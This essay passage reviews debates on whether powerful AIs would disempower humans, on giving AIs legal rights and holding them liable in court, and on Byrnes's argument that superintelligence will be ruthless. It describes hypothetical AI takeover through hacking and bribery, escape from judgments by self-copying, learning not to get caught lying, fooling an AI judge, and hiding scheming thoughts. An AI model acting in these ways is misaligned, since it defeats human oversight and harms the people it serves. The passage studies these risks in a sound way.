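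Barnett argues that weakness offers some protection, because powerful agents have little reason to attack a group that cannot obstruct them. Modern people, for example, seldom find hunter-gatherers in the way of their goals. He acknowledges that people destroy wild animals' habitats without bearing them ill will, but he thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps upgrade their own abilities. AIs might also adopt a rule against harming less capable agents, since newer models may one day outclass each of them, much as the young protect the old because they expect to grow old themselves.

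The ability to make agreements helps the weaker party only if the stronger party gains by making them, and hunter-gatherers have often lost land that other people wanted. The rule about less capable agents is more promising, but AIs that feared obsolescence could protect outdated AIs and exclude humans. Byrnes adds that agents without attachment to norms would follow such a rule only while somebody enforced it.

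Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to keep untrustworthy AIs from doing damage, joined the discussion in June 2025. He thought the main disagreement was about how AI will develop, with Barnett expecting much more gradual progress and more widely distributed abilities. That would matter in the example above, because many agents with different strengths and goals would find it harder to agree to rob people than a few powerful ones would. Barnett asked what Shlegeris meant by AIs "disempowering" humanity, since immigrants reduce natives' share of power without harming them, whereas an invading army takes it by force. Shlegeris said he was mostly worried about AIs gaining power through acts that would be crimes if people committed them, such as hacking and bribery.

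### Relying on law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why AIs might include people in their agreement. He compared a future with very capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer, and he mostly needs the inhabitants to respect his property, whether or not they share his values. If machines keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people can live well among them.

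This gives the machines a selfish reason for restraint. If they take property from one class of owners, every other owner has to worry about being next, and a law they all rely on becomes less secure. The strongest objection is that a law can protect its makers from each other while leaving outsiders unprotected. European settlers often had dependable property rights among themselves while they took land from indigenous peoples. The machines could easily draw a similar line between themselves and people, so robbing people would not threaten their own security.

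### Something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work Barnett builds on, argued for giving AIs legal rights. They model people and an AI with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to disable the other first. Protecting the AI from needless harm, as the law does for some animals, would barely change that incentive. The rights that matter are the ones companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. These let people and AIs carry out many small trades over a long time, and the value of those trades can exceed what either side would gain by attacking. Owning property also gives an AI something that a court can take away.

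The argument is strongest while people have something valuable to trade. Suppose an AI could gain 20 points by attacking, which would end trade, while peaceful trade brings it 3 points a year and has a 90% chance of continuing each year. Peace is worth 30 points on average, so the AI keeps it. If machines learn to do most of what people do, and trade falls to 1.5 points a year, peace is worth only 15 points and the AI attacks. By then, property rights would have helped it become rich. Alex Mallen, another commenter on Barnett's post, objected that selfish AIs with full autonomy could well end up with absolute power.

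Shlegeris prefers to pay AIs for their work and also watch them closely, as a bank pays its tellers but makes it hard for them to steal. Barnett doubts that payment would work without rights. He imagines a person whom aliens have created in a laboratory. The aliens promise to reward this person if he admits that his goals differ from theirs, but they will freeze him as soon as he does. He would have little reason to trust them to thaw him out and reward him. A promise to an AI therefore needs some guarantee behind it. Rights granted by law would be more credible than a company's word, though a government could also repeal them.

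### Making an AI answerable in court

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, as it finds useful. An AI could have the duty to pay for damage without having the right to vote, and nobody would first need to decide whether it was conscious. They compare this with maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it has caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. An AI that earned enough to pay for its own servers might outlive its owner and cause harm when there was no one left to sue. A court could then seize the AI's money or revoke its licence to operate.

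Leibo and colleagues themselves identify the main difficulty, which is that an AI can escape a judgment by copying itself and registering under a new name, while a person cannot easily change his face or his family. If an agent had quietly moved three quarters of its wealth to such a copy, capture would cost it only the remaining quarter. In Byrnes's example, crime would then pay up to an 80% chance of capture instead of 50%.

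Leibo and colleagues suggest several ways to make escape harder. Agents could be required to put down a deposit, and registrars could record which agent created which. Supervisors could also bear part of the penalty, and the few companies that train the underlying models could refuse to serve agents without a valid registration. But they assume those companies are already accountable. An agent running on a model it had downloaded or stolen would not need the companies' permission. Other agents would then have to refuse to deal with it, and opportunists would refuse only if they expected to suffer for dealing with it, so the same enforcement problem would arise.

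### Will the agents be opportunists?

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that AIs will care nothing for people or promises. The fact that AIs are not automatically nice does not establish this. In a 2016 Econlib reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, Bryan Caplan called that fact a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group is automatically nice. He did find it plausible that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerous.

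In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) finds that the comparison often made in headlines between AIs and psychopaths fits one kind of each. The psychopath is callous and manipulative but not impulsive, and the AI is designed to choose whatever action best achieves its given goal. She calls both "amoral calculators" because neither has guilt or compassion to hold it back. The causes differ, because a psychopath can feel pain and pleasure but not guilt or compassion, whereas there is not enough evidence that any AI feels anything.

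An agent that feels no guilt may still keep to social norms. People keep promises partly to avoid feeling guilty, but a machine whose goal included never lying would keep its word without any feelings. The theory defines the opportunist by what he pursues, and designers have some influence over what an AI pursues, though how much is disputed.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that researchers do not yet know how to prevent ruthlessness in an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people. Random actions would never found a successful company or a new science, so an AI needs some way to find the actions that would. Byrnes sees only two ways that work in practice. An AI may imitate skilled people, or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfill them. He calls the second *consequentialism*. It is typical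 of systems that plan ahead and of systems that use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards.

An agent that searches for the best means to an end will act ruthlessly unless something restrains it. In Byrnes's example, an AI trained through rewards not to lie learns instead not to get caught lying, because it was penalized only for lies that somebody discovered. People also choose actions for their consequences, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes thinks nobody has worked out how to build an equivalent into AI.

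Byrnes holds that large language models are not ruthless by default, because they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. But he believes imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of models in a virtual world for thousands of years and expecting them to invent new sciences, as humanity has done since the Stone Age. He argues that they would either fail or need some way to select ideas by results, and that this selection would over time replace what they had learned from people. He therefore thinks superintelligence will be consequentialist, whether or not it develops from language models.

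Several readers doubted that these are the only two possibilities. One pointed out that reinforcement learning is already a growing part of language model training. Byrnes replied that the amount of computing it uses matters less than whether it has displaced what the model learned from human writing. He made a testable prediction, saying he would definitely be confused if a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, turned out not to be psychopathic.

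Another reader expected developers to keep training a model's character while it learned, and thought it more than 50% likely that this would produce good-natured AIs. Byrnes answered that such training works because in human writing a promise to be honest usually comes before honest words. As a model learned more from its own results and less from human writing, that connection would weaken. He said developers could have a second, unchanging AI judge the model's behaviour, but a strong learner would find ways to fool the judge. His answer depends on how continual learning will work, which he calls vague and hypothetical, and he thinks language models may never manage it.

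A third objection was that ruthlessness is often a poor strategy. Someone who only pretended to care about his friends would end up with fewer close ones, and people who train AIs can watch them far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks a capable AI could easily keep up the pretence, because a ruthless agent can notice and copy whatever works for an honest one. He expects that if researchers learned to read an AI's thoughts, they would find it scheming, and that training it to stop would teach it to hide its thoughts. But he admits that such methods could be an important exception to his argument.

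In a further reply, a reader suggested that ruthless AIs might lie and do much damage without ever gaining control, because agents capable of real cooperation, like Gauthier's constrained maximisers, would recognise them and refuse to deal with them. The reader expects AIs to be able to infer a good deal about how other AIs make decisions. Byrnes agreed that this could change the outcome in a world of many AIs, but he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless. By Gauthier's condition, the rarer honest agents are, the better they must be at telling each other from knaves. Cooperative AIs can therefore keep out ruthless ones only if a fair number of capable AIs are not ruthless, which Byrnes denies.
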